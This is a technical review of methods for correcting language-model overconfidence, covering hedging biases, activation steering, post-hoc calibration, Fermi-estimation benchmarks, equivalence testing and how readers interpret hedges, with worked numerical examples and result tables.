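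Some failures come from the choice of uncertainty estimate and are easier to fix. In another of Ji and colleagues' examples, the model's main answer was "quinoline", but all ten samples gave the correct answer, "quinine". The entropy was again zero, because it measures how much the samples differ from one another without comparing them to the answer the user sees. A confidence score based on how many samples match the main answer would have been zero.

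The errors that remain may also do more harm. If a "yes" used to be right 75 per cent of the time and is now right 94 per cent of the time, users have good reason to rely on it more, and will check it less often, including when it is wrong. A fixed bias offers a little protection because it ignores the model's uncertainty estimate, and so adds hedges even to falsehoods that look like known facts.

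### Labels, access and new domains

The table sets out what each method requires and how far the researchers tested it on new data.

| Method | Use of answers marked right or wrong | Access | Evidence of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Training the error detector | Activations | Hedging direction works on two other datasets |
| Miao and Ungar | Training and adjusting the accuracy probe | Activations | Confidence direction works on three other datasets |
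| PCHI | Training the probe and head values on 5,000 problems | Activations and attention heads | None |
| CORAL | Training the probe on about 8,000 questions | Activations and option probabilities | Whole method works on four other multiple-choice benchmarks |
| Nikas and colleagues | Choosing the direction and its strength | Activations | Directions come from unrelated sentences, but gains are irregular |
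| RALC | Fitting two numbers | Finished text, if a second model rates its confidence | Headline gains are on familiar data |

Directions for expressed confidence transfer fairly well between datasets. Ji and colleagues' direction from TriviaQA reduced confident errors on NQ-Open by the same amount as one built from all three datasets. Miao and Ungar's direction from MATH moved Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence on TriviaQA from 6 to 77 per cent as the strength went from −0.75 to 0.75, but Qwen2.5-7B's average ranged only from 53 to 64 per cent.

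But these tests show only that one can still raise or lower the confidence on a new dataset, not that the estimate still identifies which answers are wrong. Only CORAL tested a trained estimate of this kind across datasets, and all of its tests used multiple-choice questions. A probe for errors in school mathematics might work poorly on legal questions. A correction based on it could then be worse than none, because it would add doubt to right and wrong answers almost at random. Steering may also affect unrelated tasks, so those tasks need separate tests.

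Most users of commercial services have no access to activations, so their practical choices are rewriting and, where the service offers it, a fixed bias. Rewriting with a score based on agreement among samples is usually better because the hedge then depends on the answer, but it requires several extra replies and a few labelled examples. With full access to a model, the sensible first step is to train a probe and measure how well its raw score ranks answers from the intended domain. If the score ranks them well, one can display it or use it to choose a hedge. Steering is worth adding only if it works better than using the score in these ways.

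## Testing for effects on estimation and other unrelated tasks

A correction for overconfidence should change how sure a model sounds without affecting its other behaviour. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) define specificity as the extent to which an intervention affects only its target. They separate general specificity, which covers fluency and unrelated abilities, from control specificity, which covers behaviour closely related to the target. For a bias on hedging words, tests of general specificity would include arithmetic and programming, while tests of control specificity would check whether the model still states well-known facts plainly and accurately reports how certain someone else was.

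Estimation is a good test of whether a hedging bias affects only how a model words its answers. A Fermi question asks for a rough quantity that has to be reasoned out, such as how many litres of coffee the people of Berlin drink in a day. A model might multiply 3.7 million people by 3 cups and 0.15 litres and answer 1.7 million. If the bias turns this into "perhaps 1.7 million litres", it has worked as intended. If the answer becomes 1.1 million, the bias has also changed the estimate. A numerical answer can show a drift of a few per cent, which a multiple-choice question would miss unless the drift changed the chosen option. Fermi questions also rest on uncertain assumptions, so the bias can introduce hedges at many points in the reasoning.

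No published study appears to have tested whether a hedging bias shifts Fermi estimates. But the mathematics of decoding shows how it could, and related experiments show what a good test would need.

### How a hedging bias can move a number

A bias on hedging words does not change the relative odds of any two tokens outside its list, such as two digits, when the preceding text is the same. Suppose the next token is 3 with probability 0.50, 4 with 0.30, 5 with 0.12 and "perhaps" with 0.08. A bias of 2 raises "perhaps" to 0.39 and lowers the digits to 0.33, 0.20 and 0.08, but the odds of 3 against 4 remain 5 to 3.

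Truncation can break this rule. With top-p at 0.9, the decoder would normally keep 3, 4 and 5 and drop "perhaps". If it applies the bias before truncating, it keeps "perhaps", 3 and 4, so the model can't write 5 at that position. The simplest precaution is to turn truncation off during the test.

The bias has more influence through the words the model has already written. In the coffee example, the model might write "perhaps 2 cups" instead of "3 cups", then correctly calculate 1.1 million litres from that figure. The hedge could also help by prompting the model to check a bad assumption. Errors that are consistently in one direction are the worst case because they accumulate. If each of five factors is 5 per cent too low, the product is 23 per cent too low, whereas random errors of 5 per cent would partly cancel.

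Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, give a small example of how a fixed bias links separate choices. They add a random number to each token's logit and keep these numbers the same throughout the reply. Suppose the right answer is A followed by B, and the model's logit for the right token is 0.4 higher than for the other at each step. With new random numbers at each step, AB is the most common sequence, at 36 per cent. Using the same numbers at both steps lowers AB to 20 per cent and raises AA and BB to 40 per cent each, because a bias that favours a token at one step also favours it at later steps where it competes.

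A hedging bias can also cause the model to give a range instead of a number, decline to estimate, or reach its token limit before finishing its answer.

Temperature acts directly on the digits. Raising it from 1 to 2 lowers the odds of the digit 3 over the digit 4 from 1.67 to 1.29. The effect on a number's length can be much larger. If the model adds an unwanted zero 1 per cent of the time at temperature 1, it does so 9 per cent of the time at temperature 2, and each extra zero makes the number ten times larger. But when the model reasons first, the final digits mostly repeat the result of the calculation, so temperature has most of its effect during the reasoning.

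### How well models estimate without intervention

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a benchmark of 1,000 Fermi questions from the Science Olympiad, a competition for school students. Half the questions are for fitting corrections and half for testing. Each answer is a whole power of ten, and the model gives an interval, such as 10³ to 10⁵, that should contain the answer at a requested confidence level.

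When small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were asked for intervals with 99 per cent coverage, meaning that 99 per cent of them should contain the answer, about 65 per cent did. Raising the target made little difference. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63 per cent when the target was 90, 59 when it was 95, and 64 when it was 99.

Coverage alone would reward a model for giving absurdly wide intervals, so Epstein and colleagues also used the Winkler interval score, for which lower values are better:

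score = (U − L) + (2/α) · d

L and U are the ends of the interval in powers of ten, α is 1 minus the requested confidence, and d is the distance from the interval to the right answer, or zero if the interval contains it. If the interval runs from 10³ to 10⁵ and the answer is 10⁶, the score is 2 + 20 = 22 at 90 per cent confidence and 2 + 200 = 202 at 99 per cent.

The table shows the results of two corrections for GPT-4o-mini.

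| Method | Coverage, 90% target | Coverage, 99% target | Score, 90% | Score, 95% | Score, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval as stated | 63% | 64% | 27.9 | 55.6 | 237.6 |
| Interval from token probabilities | 85% | 90% | 33.3 | 52.7 | 191.0 |
| Conformal adjustment | near target | near target | 20.8 | 42.7 | 109.0 |

The token-probability method prompts the model for a single whole number, the exponent, and reads the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens. It adds exponents to a set, most probable first, until their combined probability passes the target, then takes the interval from the smallest to the largest. If the exponents 5, 6 and 4 have probabilities of 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08, the 90 per cent interval is 5 to 6. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 0.55, 0.26 and 0.18, and the interval widens to 4 to 6. Epstein and colleagues choose the temperature on the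 training questions and apply it only to the stored probabilities.

Conformal adjustment measures how far each training answer lies outside its interval, using negative distances for answers inside. For a 99 per cent target and 500 training questions, it takes the fifth-largest distance and extends every new interval by that amount at both ends. This guarantees that the intervals contain at least 99 per cent of answers on average if the new questions resemble the training ones. Averaged over the three models, the adjustment lowered the score at the 99 per cent target by 59 per cent, although the abstract gives 54 per cent.

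The guarantee may make the intervals much less precise. With coverage near 99 per cent and a score of 109, either the adjusted intervals span tens of orders of magnitude or the few remaining misses are enormous. The adjustment also adds the same width to every interval, whether or not the model can answer the question easily.

GPT-4o-mini's original score at 99 per cent implies that its misses averaged about three powers of ten. Some of these misses may be due to errors in the reference answers. One of the published examples gives 10¹³ as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The state has an area of about 1.2 × 10¹¹ square metres and a penny covers about 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ square metres, so the answer should be about 4 × 10¹⁴.

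Epstein and colleagues suggest that coverage stays flat because a model uses only a random slice of its probability distribution each time it answers. If the slice holds 65 per cent of the distribution, coverage should be 59 per cent (0.90 × 65) for a 90 per cent target and 64 per cent for a 99 per cent target. The observed 63 and 64 per cent fit this only loosely. If the theory is right, it would help to ask for the interval many times and combine the answers. For a 90 per cent interval, one would take the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends. Epstein and colleagues prove that this recovers the full distribution's interval under their assumptions, but they report no experiment with it.

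### Medians of repeated estimates

Repeated sampling also improves the estimate itself. Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, asked ten models how many marbles, sweets or coins fit into five containers, and had them forecast economic figures and the 2024 American presidential vote in each state. The researchers drew 30 answers per question at temperature 1, with written reasoning, and compared the median with the most common answer, the mean and a single greedy answer. The median was best or tied for best in nearly every case. On the two forecasting sets, the median of 5 answers was more accurate than the most common answer among 30.

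The table shows the average error on the 15 container questions, where error is the distance from the truth divided by the truth.

| Model | Median | Most common answer | Mean | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.49 | 1.07 | 3.12 | 6.55 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.49 | 1.40 | 4,556 | 29.16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1,588 | 16.82 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.04 |

The means are so bad because a single absurd answer can dominate them. For GPT-4, which gave few such answers, the choice of method hardly mattered. The median's advantage was also less consistent in a supplementary test on the 2025 German election.

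This error measure is flawed for testing a hedging bias because it can be much larger for overestimates than for underestimates. An estimate ten times too high has an error of 9, while one ten times too low has an error of 0.9. An answer of zero always has an error of 1, so GPT-4's median did no better on average than answering zero every time. If a hedging bias made a model's estimates smaller, its average error could fall even if the estimates were no better. Errors on a logarithmic scale avoid this because they treat a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate equally.

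Medians are useful in a test because they remove much of the random variation between samples but preserve a shift that affects every sample, which is what the test should detect.

### Why digit probabilities are a poor substitute

Inspecting the probabilities of the digits would take less computation than generating many answers, but token probabilities often fail to reflect numbers, even when those numbers are in the prompt. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, gave models sentences to complete. In one, Tommy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model has to supply the colour he draws. The right probability for red is 50.3 per cent, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7 per cent.

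They tested 12 instruction-tuned models on three kinds of problem and measured the distance between each model's distribution and the correct one. On the marble problems, a simple rule that gives 70 per cent probability to the more numerous colour had a distance of 0.15, while the models' distances were between 0.30 and 0.55. Instruction tuning had made the models much more likely to name one of the two colours, but had also removed much of the entropy between them.

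The errors followed patterns unrelated to the numbers. When the prompt named purple before white, GPT-4o-mini gave purple most of the probability in all 100 variants. When the prompt named white first, the model favoured the more numerous colour in 99 of 100. Changing the temperature cannot correct the bias towards purple, because it never changes the options' ranking by probability.

*Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), an update from Kensho, the company behind the study, adds results for newer models on 10,000 new examples each. The newer models were not obviously better. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 always favoured the more numerous colour, while GPT-4.1-mini almost always favoured the colour named first. These results concern the probability of the next word, so they don't show what the models would answer if asked for the chance of drawing red. But they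 suggest that a test of estimation should use the numbers a model writes rather than the probabilities of its digits.

The marble problems are still useful for checking the decoder. A hedging bias should leave the ratio of "red" to "blue" exactly the same. If the ratio changes, the software is biasing the wrong tokens or truncating the distribution.

### A controlled test

The test should put the same questions to the same model under several conditions:

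| Condition | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| No intervention, run twice | Ordinary variation between samples |
| Hedging bias of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 | Whether any drift grows with the strength of the bias |
| The same biases on neutral words (placebo) | The effect of favouring any set of words |
| A prompt asking for caution | The effect of expressing doubt without a bias |
| A temperature that gives the same entropy as the hedging bias | The effect of a change in randomness |

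The placebo words should express no doubt but be as likely as the hedging words in the model's normal replies. In the earlier example, a bias of 2 raised the probability of a hedge from 5 to 28 per cent. The same bias on words with a total probability of 0.1 per cent raises that probability to only 0.7 per cent, which would barely change the text and so make the comparison misleading. Several placebo lists are better than one, since words such as "also" or "overall" may have effects of their own.

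The cautious prompt should produce about as much hedging as the bias. If estimates drift by the same amount under both, the expressed doubt is probably the cause, and changing the list of tokens won't solve the problem. If they drift only under the bias, the prompt is the better method. There is some reason to expect the second result. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) compared prompting with steering for controlling the tone and content of summaries. Prompting barely affected the quality of the summaries, and in larger models it controlled tone and content about as well as steering.

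The matching temperature may be below 1, because a hedging bias can lower entropy. It also has to be measured again at each strength of the bias.

Each prompt should ask for an ordinary number and a 90 per cent interval, and the analysis should use the median of, say, 15 replies per question. FermiEval's whole powers of ten are too coarse for this purpose, because an upward drift of 12 per cent would change only about one rounded answer in twenty. The main measurement is the drift on each question:

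drift = log₁₀(estimate with the bias / estimate without it)

A drift of 0.30 means that the estimate doubled, and −0.30 means that it halved. Faulty references like the one for Pennsylvania cannot distort this measure, because it doesn't use the right answer. References are needed, however, to tell whether the estimates became more accurate. Substituting the right answer for the estimate without the bias gives the error in the same units. The average error shows whether the model guesses too high or too low, and the average absolute error shows how far off it is.

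Intervals should be assessed separately from estimates because a change in their width may be an improvement. If a hedging bias widened GPT-4o-mini's intervals, their coverage might move closer to the target. The test should therefore report coverage, average width and the interval score. A shift in the estimate should count as a side effect, but a wider interval should count as one only if the interval score gets worse.

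The test should also count refusals and answers the software cannot read. Leaving them out can make a harmful intervention look helpful. Suppose a model has an average absolute error of 0.3 on 80 easy questions and 1.5 on 20 hard ones, or 0.54 overall. If the intervention makes it refuse the hard questions, its average error falls to 0.3 although no estimate has improved. A fair comparison uses only the questions answered both with and without the intervention, and reports the number of missing answers.

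### Showing that an effect is negligible

An ordinary significance test can show that a bias changed the estimates, but it can't show that the bias had no effect. Suppose 50 questions give an average drift of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 log₁₀ units. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.14, so the true effect could still be a drop of as much as 28 per cent or a rise of as much as 38 per cent.

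Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods on four models and concluded that general abilities largely survived, because only one combination of model and method caused a significant loss. But accuracy on MMLU fell by 7 or 8 percentage points in three other combinations. With 500 questions per test, these drops may be due to chance, but they are not evidence that nothing changed.

Equivalence testing assumes that the drift is unacceptably large unless the data rule this out. The largest acceptable drift is chosen before the test. A reasonable margin for Fermi estimates is 0.05 log₁₀ units, or about 12 per cent, which is small compared with the usual error. Two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level then check whether the average drift is above −0.05 and below 0.05. This is the same as requiring the 90 per cent confidence interval to lie entirely between those limits.

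If the true drift is zero, the number of questions n needed for a 90 per cent chance of passing is

n = (1.645 + 1.645)² · (s / m)²

Here s is the standard deviation of the drift across questions and m is the margin. With s = 0.5 and m = 0.05, this gives about 1,080 questions, and the confidence interval extends 0.025 on either side of the average. An average drift of 0.01 would pass, since its interval of −0.015 to 0.035 stays within the margin, but 0.03 would fail because its interval reaches 0.055.

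If its true drift were zero, a method would have an 87 per cent chance of passing when tested on all 1,000 FermiEval questions, but only a 45 per cent chance on the 500 test questions. If the true drift were 0.02, which is still harmless by this standard, a 90 per cent chance of passing would require about 2,380 questions.

The standard deviation of 0.5 is an assumption that should be checked in a small pilot study. If a few estimates change by several powers of ten, the standard deviation could easily reach 1, which would raise the number of questions needed to about 4,330. Using more samples per question can lower the standard deviation, because the medians become more stable. Researchers should also choose the margin, the main bias strength, and how to treat extreme values before they see the results.

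The questions used to choose the word list or the strength should not appear in the final test, because reusing them can exaggerate the method's effect. Dufour and colleagues tested thousands of random changes to a model's weights. The best change raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on the questions used to select it, but by only 2.4 points on new questions.

### What averages hide

The average drift can be near zero even when individual estimates change a lot. If the bias doubles half the estimates and halves the rest, the average drift is exactly zero. Comparing the spread of the drift with the spread between two runs without any intervention would reveal these changes.

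Average accuracy can also rise because a method combines several answers by voting. Dufour and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of random logit biases, scored each set on 200 questions, kept the best 50 and took a vote among their answers. This raised OLMo-3-7B's accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent. Most of the gain came from voting, since an ordinary vote among samples at temperature 0.7 reached 77.7 per cent without any bias. The result therefore doesn't show that a single random bias makes a model better at mathematics.

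Their results on classifying chemical reactions are more worrying. In a variant of the experiment with 5,000 sets of biases, the accuracy of a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 6.3 to 31.9 per cent, which is exactly what it would score by always naming the most common class. For OLMo, the vote among biased models was more accurate than a vote among models with randomly altered weights (42.7 against 39.4 per cent). But it was less accurate when every class counted equally (26.7 against 29.7 per cent), because it named the most common class more often.

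Average error can also be misleading on estimation tasks. A bias that drew every answer towards a typical round number, such as a million, could reduce the average error on questions whose answers cluster near a million, even though it made the model worse at telling large quantities from small ones. The correlation between the estimates and the right answers, both in log₁₀ units, would reveal this loss.

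A measure of the targeted behaviour can mislead if the intervention removes other outputs. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports this for steering meant to reduce social stereotypes. In pretrained models, steering suppressed the stereotyped outputs. In fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, which was not visible in the aggregate scores. Something similar could happen with hedging. Suppose 20 of 100 replies contain a hedge, and an intervention makes 40 of the other 80 unreadable. The share of readable replies with a hedge rises from 20 to 33 per cent, although the model hedges no more than before.

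Averaging over tasks hides changes in opposite directions. If one score rises by 6 points and another falls by 6, the average change is zero. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) avoid this by taking the root mean square of the changes on datasets outside the target, which is 6 in this example. They call this measure entanglement.

In one set of steering experiments, entanglement stayed below 2 per cent on reasoning tests but exceeded 10 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B on tests of how models treat users and make moral judgements. A model can therefore pass the usual mathematics and science tests even if its other behaviour has changed considerably. It can pass tests on Fermi questions despite such changes too, so a hedging bias also needs to be tested on tasks such as summarizing and translation.

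Entanglement is never exactly zero in practice, because squaring makes random changes positive. If 10 per cent of the answers on a 500-question test switch between right and wrong at random, the typical change in accuracy is 1.4 percentage points. The placebo condition is a suitable baseline for judging whether the hedging bias changed accuracy more than random switching would.

Results averaged over different strengths are also hard to interpret, because side effects may appear suddenly. Braun and colleagues steered the sentiment of summaries at strengths from −5 to 5. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, agreement with the reference summaries was stable between −1.5 and 1.5 and fell steadily beyond that. At high strengths, the models they tested began to invent facts to match the intended sentiment, and at still higher strengths they repeated the same words. Larger models tolerated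 stronger steering. A hedging bias might likewise pass an equivalence test at one strength and fail at a higher one, so each strength needs its own test.

A task can also be too hard to reveal any damage. In Goyal and Daumé's tests, Gemma-2-2B scored zero on GSM8K before and after steering, mainly because it didn't follow the required answer format. More lenient grading showed comparable performance with and without steering, but the original score would have been zero even if steering had destroyed the model's ability to do arithmetic.

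## What decoding cannot correct

An intervention may not help users find a model's mistakes, even if it leaves every unrelated task unaffected. Many corrections, such as temperature scaling of a stated percentage, only convert one confidence score into another. This can bring average confidence into line with the model's accuracy, but it can't make the score better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

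### Why rescaling preserves the ranking

Let sᵢ be the confidence in answer i, and let g be the function that converts it into a corrected confidence. Suppose g is strictly increasing, so a higher confidence always stays higher after the correction. Then for any two answers i and j,

sᵢ > sⱼ exactly when g(sᵢ) > g(sⱼ)

Accepting every answer with a confidence of at least t therefore selects the same answers as accepting those with a corrected confidence of at least g(t). The correction changes the threshold a user sets, but not the groups of answers that a threshold can select. The error rate in each group stays the same, and so does AUROC, which depends only on which answer in each pair scores higher.

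*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. The researchers tested a Qwen2.5-7B model, trained with a reward for correct answers alone, on questions from medical licensing exams. They looked for a confidence threshold above which 75 per cent of its answers would be right. Even at a stated confidence of 1, only 66.6 per cent were right, so no threshold reached the target.

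They then fitted a temperature τ, treating each stated confidence s as the probability of one of two outcomes, right or wrong:

corrected confidence = σ(log(s / (1 − s)) / τ)

The best temperature was 47.9. It squeezed the model's stated confidences, which ran from 0.5 to 1, into a range of roughly 0.50 to 0.62. A confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.51, and 0.99 becomes 0.52. The highest usable threshold was now 0.62 instead of 1, but it selected the same answers, and 66.6 per cent of them were still right. (The figure of 0.62 is partly arbitrary. The formula gives an infinite logit for a confidence of 1, so a program has to substitute a slightly smaller number.)

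The proof assumes that the same map applies to every answer. Fitting a separate temperature for each subject, as in the DACA experiments on MMLU, can change the relative ranking of answers from different subjects because it uses the subject as additional information. The proof also doesn't cover new measurements, such as agreement among samples or the output of a probe, which can rank answers differently from the original score.

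### The exception for three or more options

When a temperature scales the logits of several options, the confidence is the probability of the top option, which also depends on the logits of all the others. Changing the temperature can therefore reverse the order of two questions ranked by confidence.

| Option probabilities at temperature 1 | Top probability at temperature 1 | At temperature 2 | At very high temperatures |
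|---|---|---|---|
| Question X: 0.692, 0.308, 0 | 0.692 | 0.600 | close to 0.50 |
| Question Y: 0.792, 0.104, 0.104 | 0.792 | 0.580 | close to 0.33 |

The model is more confident on Y than on X at temperature 1, but the order reverses above a temperature of about 1.8. At temperature 1, the top option on Y is 7.6 times as likely as the next most likely option, compared with 2.2 times on X. But as the temperature rises and the distribution flattens, two other options gain probability on Y and only one does on X, because an option with zero probability stays at zero.

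Near temperature zero, the ranking depends on the gap between the two highest logits. But at very high temperatures, it depends on the gap between the highest logit and the average of all the logits, if every question has the same number of options.

A swap like this improves the ranking if the model is right on X and wrong on Y, but worsens it if the reverse is true. The temperature is usually not fitted to improve the ranking, so the only way to know whether it did is to compare AUROC before and after the fit, using questions left out of it.

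### Limits on stated confidence

A percentage that a model writes beside its answer is a single number, so the exception doesn't apply to it. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves a further limit on how well a temperature can correct such percentages. Suppose every stated confidence is above one half and the model is right less than half the time. A confidence above one half has a positive logit, and dividing it by any positive temperature leaves it positive, so the corrected confidence is still above one half. ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which means that

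ECE > 1/2 − accuracy

For example, suppose a model always states 90 per cent and is right 30 per cent of the time. A temperature of 10 lowers its confidence to 55 per cent, but no temperature lowers it below 50 per cent, so the ECE cannot fall below 0.20. Platt scaling avoids this limit because it also adds an offset to the logit, as the map in RALC does. An offset of −3.04 alone changes the stated 90 per cent to 30 per cent. The 50 per cent limit comes from treating confidence as a choice between two outcomes. A temperature applied to the logits of four answer letters could lower the top probability almost to 0.25.

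Shen tested 11 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on TruthfulQA. The version of TruthfulQA that Shen used listed the right answer first on all 817 questions, so a model that always chose A would have scored 100 per cent. Shen shuffled the options before testing. Shen fitted the corrections on 200 questions from each dataset and tested them on the rest.

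| Model and dataset | Accuracy | ECE, as stated | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 | 0.477 |
| Llama3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.519 |
| Gemma3-12B, ARC | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.655 |

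Platt scaling nearly removed the calibration error of the smallest models, but their confidence was still almost useless for finding mistakes. Gemma3-12B's confidence on ARC was also almost useless for this, even though it was well calibrated before scaling. Across all 22 combinations of model and dataset, AUROC ranged from 0.468 to 0.655. Isotonic regression calibrated about as well as Platt scaling, but it merged an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels into 5.3, leaving fewer thresholds to choose from.

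In the published table, only five combinations came within one percentage point of the predicted limit on ECE, although the abstract gives the number as eight. The other three missed the limit by 1.5 to 3.0 points, probably because the search stopped at a temperature of 100, which lowers a confidence near 100 per cent only to slightly above one half.

Shen also gives a procedure for deciding when a model may answer without a person checking. For each candidate threshold, it counts the errors among the accepted calibration answers and computes the Clopper–Pearson limit, the highest true error rate at which that many errors or fewer would still occur at least 5 per cent of the time. Because the procedure picks the best of several thresholds, it divides the 5 per cent by the number of thresholds.

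Suppose a model makes 16 errors in 200 accepted answers, or 8 per cent. The upper confidence limit on its true error rate is about 12 per cent for a single threshold and 15 per cent for the best of 20, so the model passes if users tolerate an error rate of 20 per cent but not if they tolerate only 10. To pass at 10 per cent with 20 thresholds, it could make no more than 8 errors. In the experiments, only three combinations passed at 20 per cent, all with the two largest Qwen2.5 models, and none passed at 10. With only 200 calibration questions, a model can fail at 10 per cent even if its true error rate is lower.

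The guarantee assumes that later questions are independent draws from the same source as the calibration questions. The experiments covered only multiple-choice questions and compressed versions of the models, and Shen tried a second wording of the prompt on just three of them.

The proofs hold for models of any size, but larger models may not have such low AUROCs. Within the Qwen2.5 family, AUROC on ARC rose from 0.522 for the smallest model to 0.655 for the largest, which suggests that stated confidence may become more informative with size. However, Gemma3-12B scored only 0.509 on the same questions, so size does not guarantee an improvement. The median stated confidence was between 80 and 100 per cent in every combination, so larger models were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy rose towards a level of confidence that was high at every size. If other larger models behave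 the same way, they would be overconfident again on a very hard set of questions.

### When the questions change

A correction can also fail because it was fitted on different questions from those it is applied to. The best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. A stated confidence of 95 per cent stays at 95 per cent at the first temperature and falls to 58 per cent at the second. For Gemma3-4B, the best temperature was 3.24 on ARC and 57.8 on TruthfulQA.

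Shen also chose thresholds that kept the error rate at or below 20 per cent on ARC and applied them to TruthfulQA. The last two columns show the results with a temperature fitted separately for each dataset.

| Model | Answers accepted, as stated | Error rate, as stated | Answers accepted, rescaled | Error rate, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 100% | 21.5% |
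| Llama3.1-8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% |
| Gemma3-4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | none | – |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 20.9% |

All five models exceeded the 20 per cent limit before rescaling. Most of the thresholds had accepted nearly everything, so they filtered out almost no errors when the questions became harder. Qwen2.5-7B's 30.8 per cent, for example, is its error rate on all the test questions. Rescaling helped Gemma3-12B, whose confidence had an AUROC of 0.640 on TruthfulQA, but couldn't help Llama3.1-8B, whose confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

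TruthfulQA is a severe test because its questions were designed to attract common misconceptions, and a smaller change of subject might do less damage. But the rescaling in this test used labelled answers from both datasets. Without labels for a new kind of question, a user would not know which temperature to use.

### Confidence after reasoning

Reasoning can push the probability of the final answer token close to 1 before a decoder acts on it. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested this in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models reasoned in writing and then gave an answer letter, or the label "Safe" or "Unsafe" for a message that might break content rules. With 64 samples per question, the final token had a probability above 0.99 in 95 to 99.9 per cent of samples.

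The researchers then replaced the reasoning with text the same model had written for a different question, chosen because it led to a different answer. The final answer changed to match the substituted text in 92 to 100 per cent of cases, and its probability was still close to 1. This supports the earlier suggestion that the final token's probability mostly reflects how clearly the reasoning implies the answer.

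Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers doesn't solve this problem. It makes some of the model's own samples more likely and others less likely, but almost none of these samples ended with a moderate probability. On CommonsenseQA, such training raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 67.5 to 73.7 per cent but lowered ECE only from 29.9 to 24.4. Supervised fine-tuning on the answers alone, without reasoning, lowered ECE to 7.4, with an accuracy of 68.6 per cent.

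Yaldiz and colleagues added a second term to the training loss to change the final token's probability directly. The term rewards a high probability for the chosen option when the answer is right, and pushes the probabilities of all the options towards equality when it is wrong. The table compares this method with ordinary reinforcement learning and with an alternative that needs less compute, isotonic regression applied to the ordinary model's scores. All values are percentages. The training and the isotonic map both used part of the OpenAI Moderation dataset, but neither used XSTest.

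| Model and dataset | ECE, ordinary RL | ECE, ordinary RL with isotonic map | ECE, added loss term | AUROC, ordinary RL | AUROC, added loss term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, OpenAI Moderation | 12.2 | 4.8 | 8.7 | 56.7 | 77.9 |
| 4B, OpenAI Moderation | 11.0 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 78.5 | 83.8 |
| 8B, OpenAI Moderation | 10.7 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 76.6 | 77.2 |
| 1.7B, XSTest | 20.2 | 12.8 | 15.5 | 56.0 | 73.2 |
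| 4B, XSTest | 12.2 | 11.0 | 8.9 | 56.3 | 71.5 |
| 8B, XSTest | 13.5 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 76.1 | 79.2 |

The isotonic map gave a lower ECE than the new training in five of the six comparisons, but the training improved AUROC in all six, which an order-preserving map cannot do. The training results are probably somewhat inflated, because Yaldiz and colleagues chose the checkpoint that performed best on the test set.

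The AUROCs for ordinary reinforcement learning also show that Yaldiz and colleagues go too far in concluding that the final token carries no information about uncertainty. AUROC was above 76 per cent in three of the six cases, so small differences between probabilities near 1 still helped to identify errors. A post-hoc map can enlarge these differences. At a temperature of 5, for example, two-option probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999 become 0.80 and 0.91. In the other three cases, AUROC was below 57 per cent, so there was little information to recover.

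### How readers interpret hedges

Even a hedge that matches the model's accuracy can mislead readers who interpret it differently. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested this with people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each pair of languages. In each of their two languages, participants saw 30 hard geography questions, each with only the beginning of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to use the reply or look up the answer later.

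Participants were more willing to use a reply in Japanese than in English, whether its wording was weak, moderate or strong. With strong wording, they used 79 per cent of Japanese replies and 66 per cent of English ones. Hedges are more common in everyday Japanese, so readers may take them as politeness instead of doubt. A translation into Japanese that kept every hedge could therefore make the same answer seem more reliable.

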